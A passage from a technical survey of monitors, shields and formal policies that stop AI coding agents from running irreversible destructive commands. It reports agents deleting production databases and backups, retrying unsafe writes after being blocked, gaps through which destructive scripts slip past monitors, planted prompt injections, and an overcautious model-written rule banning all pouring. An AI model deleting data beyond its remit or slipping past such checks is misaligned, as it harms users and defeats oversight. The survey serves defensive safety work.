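| Only the live copy exists | Yes | No | A disk failure destroys the last copy before the agent can act |
| Only the backup exists | Yes | Yes | The agent can keep the backup or restore from it |
| Neither exists | No | No | This is the disaster |

A second pass removes nothing more, so the winning region consists of the two states with a backup.

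Now suppose both copies exist and the agent proposes deleting the backup. A simple monitor might require only that at least one copy remain after the command. It would allow the deletion because the live copy remains. The shield blocks the deletion because it leads to a state outside the winning region. No unique data is lost at that point, but a single disk failure could then destroy the database permanently.

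Precondition checks aren't inherently weaker than shields, since someone could have written the better precondition, "a backup must remain after the command", by hand. In a model this small, the shield is in effect a precondition check whose preconditions a program has worked out from the possible consequences. Computing preconditions this way becomes useful when the right one is less obvious, like the 93-litre limit for the water tank.

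The shield would also let the agent delete the live database while a backup exists. The data would survive, but the service would go down until someone restored the database. A shield enforces only the property it was given, so preventing outages would require a different property.

The example also shows how a crude model can cause false positives. Suppose the database has five backups but the model records only whether a backup exists. A cautious designer has to assume that deleting any backup might remove the last one, so the shield blocks a routine clean-up of old backups. The shield interferes as little as possible given the model, but that can still mean blocking a lot of harmless work. Counting the backups would solve this problem but require more states in the model.

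A more serious limitation is that the shield guarantees nothing if the database has no backup when the agent starts work, because the state is already outside the winning region. If the disk survives the first round, the shield's rule permits only making a backup, since no other action leads back into the winning region. If the disk fails first, no action leads back. Real work often starts without a backup, for example when a user has uncommitted edits.

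Making the model more realistic can even leave the winning region empty. If a fire can destroy all copies at once, the environment can cause the disaster from any state, so no shield of this kind can guarantee anything. Keeping a backup is still much safer than deleting it, but a shield needs probabilities to represent that difference.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. The risk of an action is the lowest probability of disaster that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield permits an action if

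δ × risk of the action ≤ risk of the safest action

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield permits only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it permits those that are at most twice as risky, and with δ = 0 it permits everything. A workspace without a backup is no longer a special case, because the shield can still compare the options there. If the safest action carries no risk at all, however, the shield blocks every riskier one for any δ above 0. In the model where only the agent could destroy the backup, it would therefore still forbid the deletion.

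The researchers usually look only a limited number of steps ahead, because over an unlimited period the probability of disaster is often 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in the model accumulate. They tested a ten-step shield on Pac-Man during training. In a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding it. Computing the shield for that maze took about six hours on one processor core.

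Probabilistic shields have a weakness that matters for backups. Suppose, in an invented example, the live copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost each round, including a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that destroys every copy. The shield looks ten rounds ahead and uses δ = 0.5.

If the agent keeps the backup, the risk over ten rounds is about 0.10%. If it deletes the backup, the risk is about 0.19%, on the assumption that it will make a new backup at the next opportunity and be unprotected for only one round. The second figure is less than twice the first, so the shield permits the deletion. By the same calculation, the shield permits the agent to put off making a new backup in every later round. An agent that never makes one loses the data within 1,000 rounds with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a backup throughout, the probability would be about 10%.

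Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability. They mention the alternative of assuming the worst later choices instead of the best, but this may leave the agent with no permitted action. Assuming the best seems especially unwise for a language-model agent, since an agent that could be relied on to make the best choices would not need a monitor.

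*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, no shield can keep the total risk below a fixed limit and still permit every agent that respects the limit. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which actions have random outcomes with known probabilities. To illustrate the proof, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent works on server 1 or server 2. On each server, the agent can either do something safe or run a command that is certain to destroy the data. The limit on the total risk is 50%.

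An agent that would run the destructive command only on server 1, or only on server 2, has a total risk of 50%, so the shield should permit it. But a shield that permits the command on both servers also permits an agent that would run it on whichever server the coin selects, which has a risk of 100%. The shield can't distinguish these agents because it observes only the selected server. It must either exceed the risk limit or block some agents that are within it.

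Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An optimistic shield adds up the risk the agent has taken beyond that of the safest choices, and restricts the agent to the safest actions once another choice would exceed the allowance. It never interferes with an agent that respects the limit, but it doesn't guarantee the limit, and in tests it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A pessimistic shield guarantees the limit by assuming the worst about everything it hasn't observed. In tests it permitted only the actions that a shield that doesn't use probabilities would permit. They also build shields step by step from logs of past behaviour, permitting a logged choice only if the total risk stays below the limit. These shields permit considerably more than the pessimistic shield and keep the guarantee, but they may need large logs.

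For irreversible commands, it makes sense to give up some permissiveness to keep the guarantee. But the guarantee depends on how accurate the probabilities in the model are, and nobody has reliable figures for how often a given agent's workspace loses its only copy of something.

### Where a shell departs from the theory

Computing a shield requires a finite set of actions. A shell accepts an unlimited number of commands, so a designer has to map each one to an action in the model, such as "delete the backup". That mapping has the same gaps as a deny list. If it classifies a destructive script as harmless, the shield allows the script and the proof no longer applies. If the shield instead blocks every unrecognised command, it produces the same kind of false positives as an allow list.

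The theory also needs a model of what each action does. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach and argue it is unavoidable when safe actions depend on the state of the environment. Software can produce the model for simple games. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates one for grid worlds with a single function call, then computes the shield once before training. No comparable tool could describe every program a shell can start or every remote service those programs can reach.

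If a shield's model of its environment is wrong, the shield can satisfy its specification while data is lost. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, the agent wins automatically if the environment does something that the model rules out. This is reasonable for a proof, because a shield can't plan for events that its model excludes. But a model in which PocketOS's backups survived the deletion of the storage volume would have put the agent in the winning region until both were deleted. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several studies of shields for environments with unknown dynamics, but learning a model from experience is unattractive if it involves deleting databases.

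Basic shielding also assumes that the current state is always known. A shell monitor may find a backup file without confirming that anyone can restore from it, or it may miss a copy that exists, like Grigorev's hidden snapshot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) handles noisy sensor readings by replacing the yes-or-no verdict with probabilities. For irreversible commands, counting only confirmed copies is simpler and safer. This causes some false positives, but the agent can often resolve them by making a new backup.

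Finally, the theory assumes that each action happens immediately after it is checked. In a shell, other programs keep running between the check and the action. For example, the monitor may confirm that a backup exists, but a scheduled clean-up may remove it a second later, before the approved command deletes the live copy. A designer can add such events to the model as extra environment moves, but this shrinks the winning region, so the monitor blocks more commands. The designer can also lock the backup until the command finishes. Long commands widen the gap, because a script that runs for an hour is checked only at the start.

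These assumptions are much easier to meet at an interface narrower than the shell. A hosting provider's API, for example, has a limited number of operations with documented effects, and the provider knows which backups exist and can lock them. A shield placed there could reasonably guarantee that no request removes the last backup of a production database, even if the agent sends the request from a script whose effects a shell monitor failed to detect.

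## Checking the state of the machine before a command runs

A precondition monitor is much simpler than a shield. Before each command runs, it checks a few conditions on the machine's current state and blocks the command if any of them is false. It needs no model of the future, so it can work in an ordinary shell, but someone has to choose the right conditions. Most published monitors of this type check whether a command will run without an error. Researchers have barely begun to test whether a command's effects can be undone.

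### From command to verdict

Take the earlier example of `rm -rf notes` in a project under Git. A precondition monitor handles the command in four steps:

1. It parses the text into a program (`rm`), options (`-rf`) and a target (`notes`).
2. It derives the facts on which a safe deletion depends. Here the main one is that Git's history contains the current version of every file in the folder.
3. It probes those facts with commands that only read. `git status`, for example, lists files with uncommitted changes.
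4. It allows the command if every fact is true, blocks it if any fact is false, and abstains if it can't find out.

The harness can't act on an abstention, so the operator has to decide in advance whether it means allow, block or ask.

### Preconditions for four destructive commands

The second step depends on knowing what each program destroys. The table gives preconditions for four common commands.

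| Command | What must be true | Read-only probe | Is the probe cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | No tracked file has uncommitted changes, and no untracked file is in the way of one that Git will write | `git status`, and the target commit's list of files | Yes |
| `git clean -fd` | Every file it would delete has a copy elsewhere, or someone can rebuild it | `git clean -nd`, which lists the files without deleting them | Yes for the list, no for whether anyone needs the files |
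| `rm -rf` on a folder | The resolved path is the intended folder, and a copy outside it holds the current version of every file | Follow links, list the files, run `git status` | Usually, if the folder is under Git |
| `DROP TABLE` | The connection is to the intended database, and a recent, tested backup contains the table | Ask the database for its name, list the backups, look up the last test restore | Yes for the name, no for the test itself |

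According to the manual page *git-reset(1)*, `git reset --hard` discards changes to tracked files and also deletes any untracked files that are in the way, which people easily forget. An ordinary `git status` leaves out files that the project tells Git to ignore, so the monitor has to request those too. Losing commits is less of a worry. Rocketeers' *git reset --hard explained (soft vs mixed vs hard)* notes that a user can usually still find them for a while through the reflog, Git's local record of earlier positions, but that the reflog does not bring back uncommitted work. A monitor can therefore allow a reset by five commits if the working folder is clean. Destructive Command Guard blocks the same command whatever the folder contains.

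`git clean` deletes files that Git never stored, so a check for changes to tracked files misses them. A dry run with the agent's other options lists exactly what the command would delete. With `-x`, the command also deletes ignored files. Many of these are compiled programs that a build will recreate, but others hold local settings or passwords. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that Git covers neither untracked files nor local configuration that the project ignores. No probe can determine whether someone still needs such a file. The user could name a few folders that are safe to rebuild, and the monitor could require a copy of everything else.

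Before the monitor can check a recursive delete, it has to resolve variables, wildcards and links. CARE also follows links, but it scores every path in the workspace as harmless, while a precondition monitor inspects their contents. If the target is the whole project, including Git's local history, the monitor has to confirm that a remote server has every commit, even those on branches the agent isn't using.

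Dropping a table is the hardest case to check because the backup may be old or incomplete, or the same deletion may remove it, as happened to PocketOS. The only convincing test is to restore the backup into a spare database and compare the result, which can take hours. An operator can schedule that test and have the monitor check when it last succeeded. Rows added since the backup would still be lost. For a small table, exporting a fresh copy just before the drop may be easier than proving that an old backup is good enough.

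### A command can work perfectly and still destroy data

Preconditions come in two kinds. A *validity precondition* must be true for the command to work as written: the program exists, it supports the options, and the file is where the agent expects it. A *recovery precondition* must be true for someone to be able to undo the result.

A monitor that checks only whether a command is valid can flag harmless deletions and allow destructive ones. For example, it flags a mistaken but harmless attempt to delete `notes` when `notes` doesn't exist, but allows the deletion when `notes` holds a week of uncommitted work, because the command is then valid.

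The same problem affects commands that don't look like deletions. In one task from *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the user asks for certain files to be copied into a folder called `fails`. The test setup already includes that folder, with a file called `KEEP.txt` in it. A careless copy could replace what is already there without any error. A monitor could easily check whether the destination exists, but it would do so only if its designer had thought about overwriting.

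### Monitors that detect invalid commands

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a monitor that checks whether shell commands are valid. The monitor uses the shell to parse each command without running it, looks for the program on the machine, and compares the options with those in the program's help text. The test covered 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from a public collection of examples. Althoubi altered commands to produce 1,986 invalid ones in each of four categories: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, a made-up long option (such as `--colour` for a program without it), and a made-up short option.

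| Checks used | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax, and program exists | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program and options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The syntax and program checks catch every command in their own two categories, which make up exactly half of the invalid commands, so the 50% detection rate reflects how Althoubi composed the test. The lack of false positives is more informative, though it applies only to complete commands in a normal set-up. For example, the program check can fail to find a shortcut that the user has defined and so reject a valid command.

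The option check catches 91.6% of the made-up options and causes all 198 false positives. Each time, the option was real but the monitor had failed to extract it from the help text. Althoubi's remedy is to skip options with one dash and several letters, which are hard to interpret. This doesn't lower the detection rate in the test, because none of the made-up options had that form, but the monitor also wouldn't check the `-rf` in `rm -rf`.

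Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, went further and checked what a command assumes about the project. They write φ(a) for the set of facts that an action *a* assumes, and define the violated ones in the current state *s* as

H(a, s) = { p in φ(a) : p is false in s }

The monitor flags the action if H contains anything. For `python reproduce.py`, it checks that the script exists in the current folder. It then reads the script and checks that each imported module is available and contains the names the script uses.

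Of 4,398 recorded runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, 43.9% contained at least one call that relied on a false assumption about the agent's environment. Over 85% of these calls involved files or Python modules.

Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four agents, of which 1,401 were invalid. It caught 72.2% of the invalid actions and wrongly flagged 64 of the 1,107 valid ones (5.8%), giving a precision of 0.940 and an F1 of 0.817. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds, but one in 20 took more than 307 milliseconds. The best of three model judges reached an F1 of 0.604, and all three had median times above 14 seconds.

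The high share of invalid actions in the test again inflates F1. A crude version of StateMirror that flagged every assumption without checking it scored 0.728, well above the model judges, even though it blocked 90% of the valid actions. In live use on 385 tasks, the full StateMirror issued only 50 warnings for 3,829 actions, and 46 of the flagged actions then failed.

About three quarters of the 390 misses came from errors in extracting code, commands or files, so the monitor never derived the assumption it should have tested. Only 13 came from the probing itself. Reading a machine's state is much easier than working out which part of it a command depends on. A monitor that instead checks whether files can be recovered would have the same difficulty with a script that deletes them through a library.

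Neither study measures protection against destructive commands. Both count a command as bad if it can't work as written, and most commands that fail do little damage. A monitor could detect every invalid command in both tests and still allow every irreversible one. Althoubi says the method can't catch a valid command that has a harmful effect. The practical benefit Shan and colleagues report is less wasted effort: in the 79 tasks where StateMirror blocked invalid actions, the agent took 15.8% less time and solved 48 tasks, the same number as without it.

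### When the agent's notes are out of date

An agent may issue a valid but destructive command because it holds a false belief, as happened with `terraform destroy` in Grigorev's project. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, which is that the notes an agent keeps from one task to the next can become outdated. In their example, an agent has recorded that a branch is unprotected, and it still proposes a force-push after the branch has become protected.

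StateWise tests which notes affect the agent's proposed action by removing or changing one note at a time and having the agent plan again. If the action changes, it depended on that note. StateWise then verifies the note with a read-only check or, if the note concerns the developer's intentions, with a question. After StateWise corrects any errors, the agent makes a new plan, and a final check compares that plan with the corrected facts. If a note that the action depends on remains unresolved, no command runs.

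The researchers tested this on 150 coding tasks, 25 of which the agent should have refused.

| Condition | Correct and safe | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| All notes correct, no StateWise | 80.7% | 0% |
| One note wrong, no StateWise | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| The relevant note removed, no StateWise | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| One note wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

A single wrong note caused most of the damage, but removing it left the agent without information it needed. In a second set of 150 tasks, agents told to inspect the current state did so in only 105 and acted unsafely in 15.3% of the 150. StateWise again had no unsafe actions. This is good evidence that the harness should do the checking, though each test involved one planted error and a simulated developer.

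StateWise still does not test whether what a command destroys could be recovered. If the notes correctly identify a folder and the developer wants it deleted, the facts behind the deletion are all true. But the folder may hold the only copy of something the developer has forgotten.

### Testing whether a loss can be recovered

In the closest work on recovery, *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) call an action exactly restorable only if it meets three conditions. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Grigorev's database would have failed the second condition because only Amazon's staff could reach the surviving snapshot.

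One system sorts tool calls into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. An action can move to the "restorable" class if the harness saves the earlier state and confirms that the copy is complete before the action runs. The classifier does neither of these itself. If the save fails, the action keeps its original, stricter class.

Waghmare and Sufi then tried to undo actions on files, Git repositories and small SQLite databases. Restoring a saved file worked in all four variants they tested when there were no later changes. When someone else had edited another paragraph in the meantime, restoring the whole file erased that person's work in all four. Merging the versions preserved it, and the merge stopped without changing anything when both edits affected the same line. Similarly, in the database trials, dropping a table that the agent had created put the database back as it was but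 also destroyed a row that someone had added since.

Git's documented way of undoing a commit worked in ordinary cases, but during an unfinished merge it restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. So a monitor can't treat a command as recoverable just because an undo command exists. It also has to check that the undo works in the current state and won't destroy anything newer.

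These trials are small and deliberately chosen, and they test recovery methods more than monitors. The classes are also open to dispute. Sufi reviewed 148 of the system's ratings with the help of an AI model, agreed with 75, and judged 67 too low and six too high.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a monitor that actually blocks on this basis. Before each call that changes something, it searches for a sequence of calls that could reverse the change, using hand-written rules and the current state. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the sequence is only as good as its weakest step:

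score of the sequence = lowest score of any step

The monitor blocks the call if it finds no sequence or if the score is below 0.80. The tests ran six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. In the shop they often fell, probably because the monitor blocked returns and exchanges that customers had asked for. GPT-OSS-120B's score there fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

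The search for an undo may have contributed little even to the gains. In a separate airline test with Qwen3-8B, the score rose by 0.080 with the full rules and by 0.087 with rules so restrictive that the monitor blocked nearly every change. Kang and colleagues did not label the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the study gives no false-positive rate.

The shop results suggest that when there is no way to recover what a command would delete, the monitor should normally ask the user rather than block the command. People delete things permanently on purpose, and a monitor that never permits it will get in their way. But none of these studies reports how many destructive shell commands a recovery check would miss, or how many acceptable ones it would block. The case for such checks still rests mainly on reasoning and on accidents like those at PocketOS and in Grigorev's project.

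### When the monitor cannot find out

StateMirror allows an action if it can't determine whether a fact is true, and Althoubi's monitor admits a command whose options it can't verify. That default makes sense for checking whether a command is valid, because a miss usually just causes an error message. Using it to check whether a command's effects can be undone would be a mistake. If a wrong deletion destroys 40 hours of work and answering a question takes one minute, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong deletion exceeds 1 in 2,400. These numbers are invented, and they ignore that people stop reading frequent prompts. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier uses the safer default and treats any call it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

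The harness can avoid many of these questions by setting up the required state itself. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that starts each task on a new Git branch in a separate folder. If the user has uncommitted changes, the assistant copies them there and commits them before the agent begins. The agent therefore works with the same files as the user but leaves the user's folder untouched. However, if the project isn't under Git or has no commits yet, the assistant runs the agent directly in the user's folder, even though Git has nothing to restore in either case.

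Remote systems cause more abstentions. A monitor on a laptop can't detect whether a cloud provider keeps deleted volumes, or whether a colleague has pushed new work since the last download. The operator can give the monitor a separate password that only permits reading the provider's list of backups. The monitor still can't find copies that the provider doesn't list, or confirm that a listed backup will restore. If the monitor has no access at all, it should ask the user.

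### When the state changes after the check

The state of the machine can change after the monitor checks it and before the command runs, so the check may no longer hold. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents, which often read something in one step and act on it several steps later. Its defences included rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes, and merging the check and the action into one tool. Together they reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

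Combining the check and the change into one step works much better when the system that makes the change also enforces the condition. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this with 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file record that nothing refers to. They made another program's change land between the check and the write. Some of these changes made the operation unsafe, and others, such as an updated audit note, didn't matter.

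| Method | Unsafe writes, all trials | Harmless changes that caused a block |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Write only if the record's version is unchanged | 0% | 80% |
| Write only if the safety condition is still true | 0% | 0% |

The separate check did not prevent unsafe writes when a change was forced into the gap between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random times, it allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, because the gap was very short. Without a check, writes based on what the agent had read 0.3 seconds earlier were unsafe in up to 66% of attempts. A quick check immediately before a command is therefore well worth having, even though it can't guarantee safety.

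The version method also depends on where the version number comes from. When the researchers used the number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models copied it wrongly. When the harness recorded the number itself, no decisions led to unsafe writes.

A condition written into a command guards only against the problems it checks for. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions didn't cover, and the conditions stopped none of them. In one, another program added a reference to a file record just before the record was deleted. Adding a check for references helped if the new reference was already saved, but failed in all 100 trials where the two operations overlapped. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to acquire the same lock first, so that one waited for the other.

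Only a few shell commands accept a condition. Git, for example, can force-push only if the remote branch is still at a stated commit, so the server rejects the push if a colleague has added work since. The harness should supply the commit it checked. This prevents the push from overwriting unseen work, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has a copy of the commits being replaced.

A file edit can also be made conditional on the file's current contents. Althoubi found that edits addressed by line number damaged 99.1% of files after the lines had shifted by one. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never changed the wrong place, provided the program refused ambiguous matches.

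For `rm`, a monitor can rename the folder, then check and delete the renamed folder. Renaming takes a single step within one disk. Afterwards, programs that look for the old name can no longer add files to the folder, although a program that already has one of its files open can keep writing to that file. If disk space allows, the monitor can keep the renamed folder for a few days instead of deleting it, so that the deletion can be undone.

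The message an agent receives after a block also matters, because agents retry. In the same database tests, when the message reported only that the version had changed and small open models then read a possibly outdated copy of the data, they repeated the unsafe write after 48.2% of blocks. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. A precondition monitor already has this information, so it can return a message such as "three files in `notes` have uncommitted changes".

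## Formal policies and verified plans for agents

The conditions in a precondition monitor are usually written in program code, which few users will read. Several research systems instead use an explicit policy, written in a language with an exact meaning. A program can enforce the policy on every action, and some systems can prove that an agent's whole plan complies before the agent does anything. Most of this work concerns tools with one fixed purpose, such as cancelling a flight, which are a much easier case than the shell.

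### Trigger, check and enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing rules about agents. The trigger clause names an event, the check clause lists conditions that must all be true, and the enforce clause states what the monitor then does. This rule for deletions combines an event and a condition that they list for code agents:

```
rule @inspect_deletion
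trigger
    PythonREPL
check
    is_destructive_cmd
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The agent uses a tool called `PythonREPL` to run Python code, which can start shell commands. Before each use of the tool, the monitor calls `is_destructive_cmd`, which returns true if the code contains a destructive command such as `rm`. If the function returns true, the user decides whether the code may run. Other rules can stop the agent, run a prepared action or make the model reconsider.

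The language relies on the check function for the hard part. A function that searches for text makes the rule an ordinary static rule in a neater layout, while one that runs `git status` makes it a precondition check.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on RedCode-Exec, a set of risky coding tasks that also supplied some of CARE's test commands. RedCode-Exec covers 25 kinds of risk with 30 tasks each. Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules from the descriptions of those risks. The agent tried to run code in 422 of the 750 tasks, and the rules flagged 333 of those runs, or 79%. The published headline figure is "over 90%", which would be consistent with leaving out two kinds of programming bug that the tasks requested but the agent's code did not contain. Without those two kinds, the rate is 91% (333 of 364).

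The researchers then reviewed the flagged code in the role of the user and let 58 of the 333 programs run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. The test included no ordinary coding tasks, so it doesn't measure the false-positive rate for normal work. It also provides no evidence about deletions, because the agent refused all 30 tasks in the category "Delete sensitive files" and there was no such code for the rules to check.

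OpenAI's o1 model also wrote a set of 25 rules after receiving a tenth of the tasks as examples. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining tasks. Wang and colleagues tested their own rules on a different set of cases, so this figure doesn't show that o1's rules were better. The o1 rules missed some cases because they followed the examples too closely. For instance, the rule against deleting important configuration files covered the files and folders in the examples, but not similar ones. In a separate test with a household robot, o1 was asked to prevent unsafe pouring and wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering the plants.

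### Proving a plan before it runs

AgentSpec checks actions as they come up. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, also check the agent's plan before it calls any tool.

In Soteria every tool has a contract. The precondition states what must be true of the inputs, and the postcondition states what the tool promises about the result. A payment tool, for example, may require a positive amount and promise to return a confirmation number. Policy rules are formulas about the record of tool calls. An airline's rule that the agent must check for flown flights before cancelling a reservation becomes:

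for every call *c* to Cancel, there is an earlier call *d* to No-Flown with *d*.reservation = *c*.reservation and *d*.result = true

A language model drafts the contracts and formulas from the written policy, and people correct them. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks.

The agent writes its plan as a kind of flowchart in which each step calls at most one tool and the branches depend on earlier results. Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a program that proves properties of other programs. In the table, Σ(*s*) is everything known to be true when the plan reaches step *s*, *g* is the condition on a branch, and *P* is a tool's precondition.

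| Check | What Dafny has to prove | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Contract satisfaction | Σ(*s*) and *g* together imply *P* | A tool call with invalid inputs |
| Progress | Σ(*s*) is possible, and implies that at least one branch condition is true | A step that the plan can never reach, or one where it gets stuck |
| Policy compliance | Every policy formula is true at every possible end of the plan | A path that breaks a rule |

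In one example, the agent plans to look up a reservation and cancel it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The inputs are valid and the plan can't get stuck, but no path includes the required check for flights already flown. Dafny therefore can't prove that the plan complies with the policy, so the agent receives the rule that the plan broke and revises it. If all eight retries fail, the agent continues with the best partly verified plan.

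The model may not follow a verified plan, so a monitor checks each proposed call at run time. It adds the call to the record of earlier calls, evaluates the formulas and blocks the call if it would violate one. The agent can then consult the rest of the plan to find a permitted way to continue.

The plan check also covers duties that a monitor cannot enforce by blocking commands. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can block the write, but it can't make the agent read the file back. Dafny can at least prove that every path in the plan that writes the file also reads it back.

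### What the zero violations mean

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. The airline and retail tasks simulate customer service. The others come from Toolathlon and involve a terminal, files and documents, so they are closest to a coding agent's work. For comparison, the researchers translated their formulas into AgentSpec rules. These are the results with Claude Opus 4.6:

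| Tasks | Guard | Completed | Completed without a violation | Violations in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | None | 64.0% | 52.0% | 11 |
| | AgentSpec | 62.0% | 56.0% | 7 |
| | Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0 |
| Retail (114) | None | 53.5% | 46.5% | 17 |
| | AgentSpec | 44.7% | 37.7% | 13 |
| | Soteria | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0 |
| Toolathlon (43) | None | 30.2% | 11.6% | 34 |
| | AgentSpec | 27.9% | 9.3% | 30 |
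| | Soteria | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0 |

Soteria had no violations with the other three models either. But the researchers counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor should have none. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The result is good evidence that the monitor works as designed, but it provides little evidence about whether the formulas capture what the airline wanted.

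The run-time monitor reduced violations more than the proofs did. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, the agent committed 13 violations when it followed an unverified plan, 10 when Dafny had checked the plan, and 12 when it could reuse small verified plans. It committed none with the run-time monitor.

The plans were more useful as guidance. Without them, Opus often gathered all the information for a retail request and then handed the customer to a human. On Toolathlon, however, Opus completed eight of the 43 tasks with Soteria and 13 without any guard, though only five of those 13 were free of violations. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria completed 50.8% without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. He and colleagues do not report how many acceptable calls the monitor blocked.

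### Predicting where the agent is heading

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, earlier named Pro2Guard, that tries to intervene before a violation is close. An expert picks a few yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. It uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

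An invented example shows the calculation for a coding agent. When all work is saved, the agent's next move is to finish the task in 60% of cases and to create unsaved work in 40%. From unsaved work, it saves in 90% of cases and loses the work in 10%. If *a* is the probability of staying safe from the saved state and *b* the probability from the unsaved state, then

*a* = 0.6 + 0.4*b* and *b* = 0.9*a*

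which gives *a* ≈ 0.94 and *b* ≈ 0.84. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor stays quiet while everything is saved and intervenes as soon as there is unsaved work.

ProbGuard uses an agent's past behaviour to estimate how likely the agent is to avoid disaster. In one respect, this suits a language-model agent better than a shield, which would check whether the agent can still avoid disaster and so assumes that it will make good choices later.

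ProbGuard was tested on simulated driving and household tasks, but not on shell commands. Without a monitor, 40.6% of the household runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping the agent whenever the probability fell below 0.9 cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but completed tasks fell to 10.4%. When a warning was added to the agent's prompt instead, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of its tasks. In the driving tests, the false-positive rate on safe drives rose from 0% with a threshold of 0.3 to 75% with 0.5 and 100% with 0.7.

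A proof shows that, given enough recorded runs, the method's estimate is probably close to the true value. For the household models, getting within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. The researchers used 30 per task, and they present the results as a test of usefulness and don't claim the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything in the past that affects the agent's next move.

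The risk of rare disasters is especially hard to estimate. If an agent has been in a state 200 times and has never lost data there, a simple count puts the risk at zero. ProbGuard can instead add one imaginary case for each possible next state. With four such states, the estimate becomes 1/204, or about 0.5%. Neither estimate reflects much knowledge of the true risk, and an error of 10 percentage points would be far too large for a command that destroys a production database.

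### When a model writes the policy

Writing formal rules takes skill, so other systems delegate it to a language model and add a mathematical check. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model turn a safety request into a Python function that allows or denies actions. The model also writes conditions that the function must satisfy, and a verifier called Nagini proves that it does:

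{precondition} policy function {postcondition}

The proof shows that if the precondition is true when the function starts, the postcondition will be true when it ends. This catches programming errors in the policy but not a misunderstanding of the request, which may well end up in both the function and its conditions. VeriGuard tries to reduce this risk by asking the user about ambiguities first.

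Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, address a different problem. As in ClawGuard, a model drafts a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request, but an agent often discovers later that it needs another tool. Planted instructions can create the same apparent need. Progent lets the model propose changes to the policy and uses a solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, to compare the old policy *P* with the new one *P′*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* permits, the change takes effect automatically only when

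*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any change that would permit a new call needs approval, so the agent's permissions can't grow unnoticed, even if planted text has misled the model that drafts the policy.

In tests with simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools, Progent reduced successful prompt injections from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though it approved every request for wider permissions. None succeeded when a person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, few enough for a person to read properly. But a destructive call needs no approval if it was already permitted.

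### What the proofs take for granted

| System | What it guarantees | Where the policy comes from | How it learns about the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The monitor intervenes whenever a rule's conditions are true | A person or a model | Check functions |
| Soteria | No call breaks a written formula | A model drafts it and people correct it | The record of tool calls and results |
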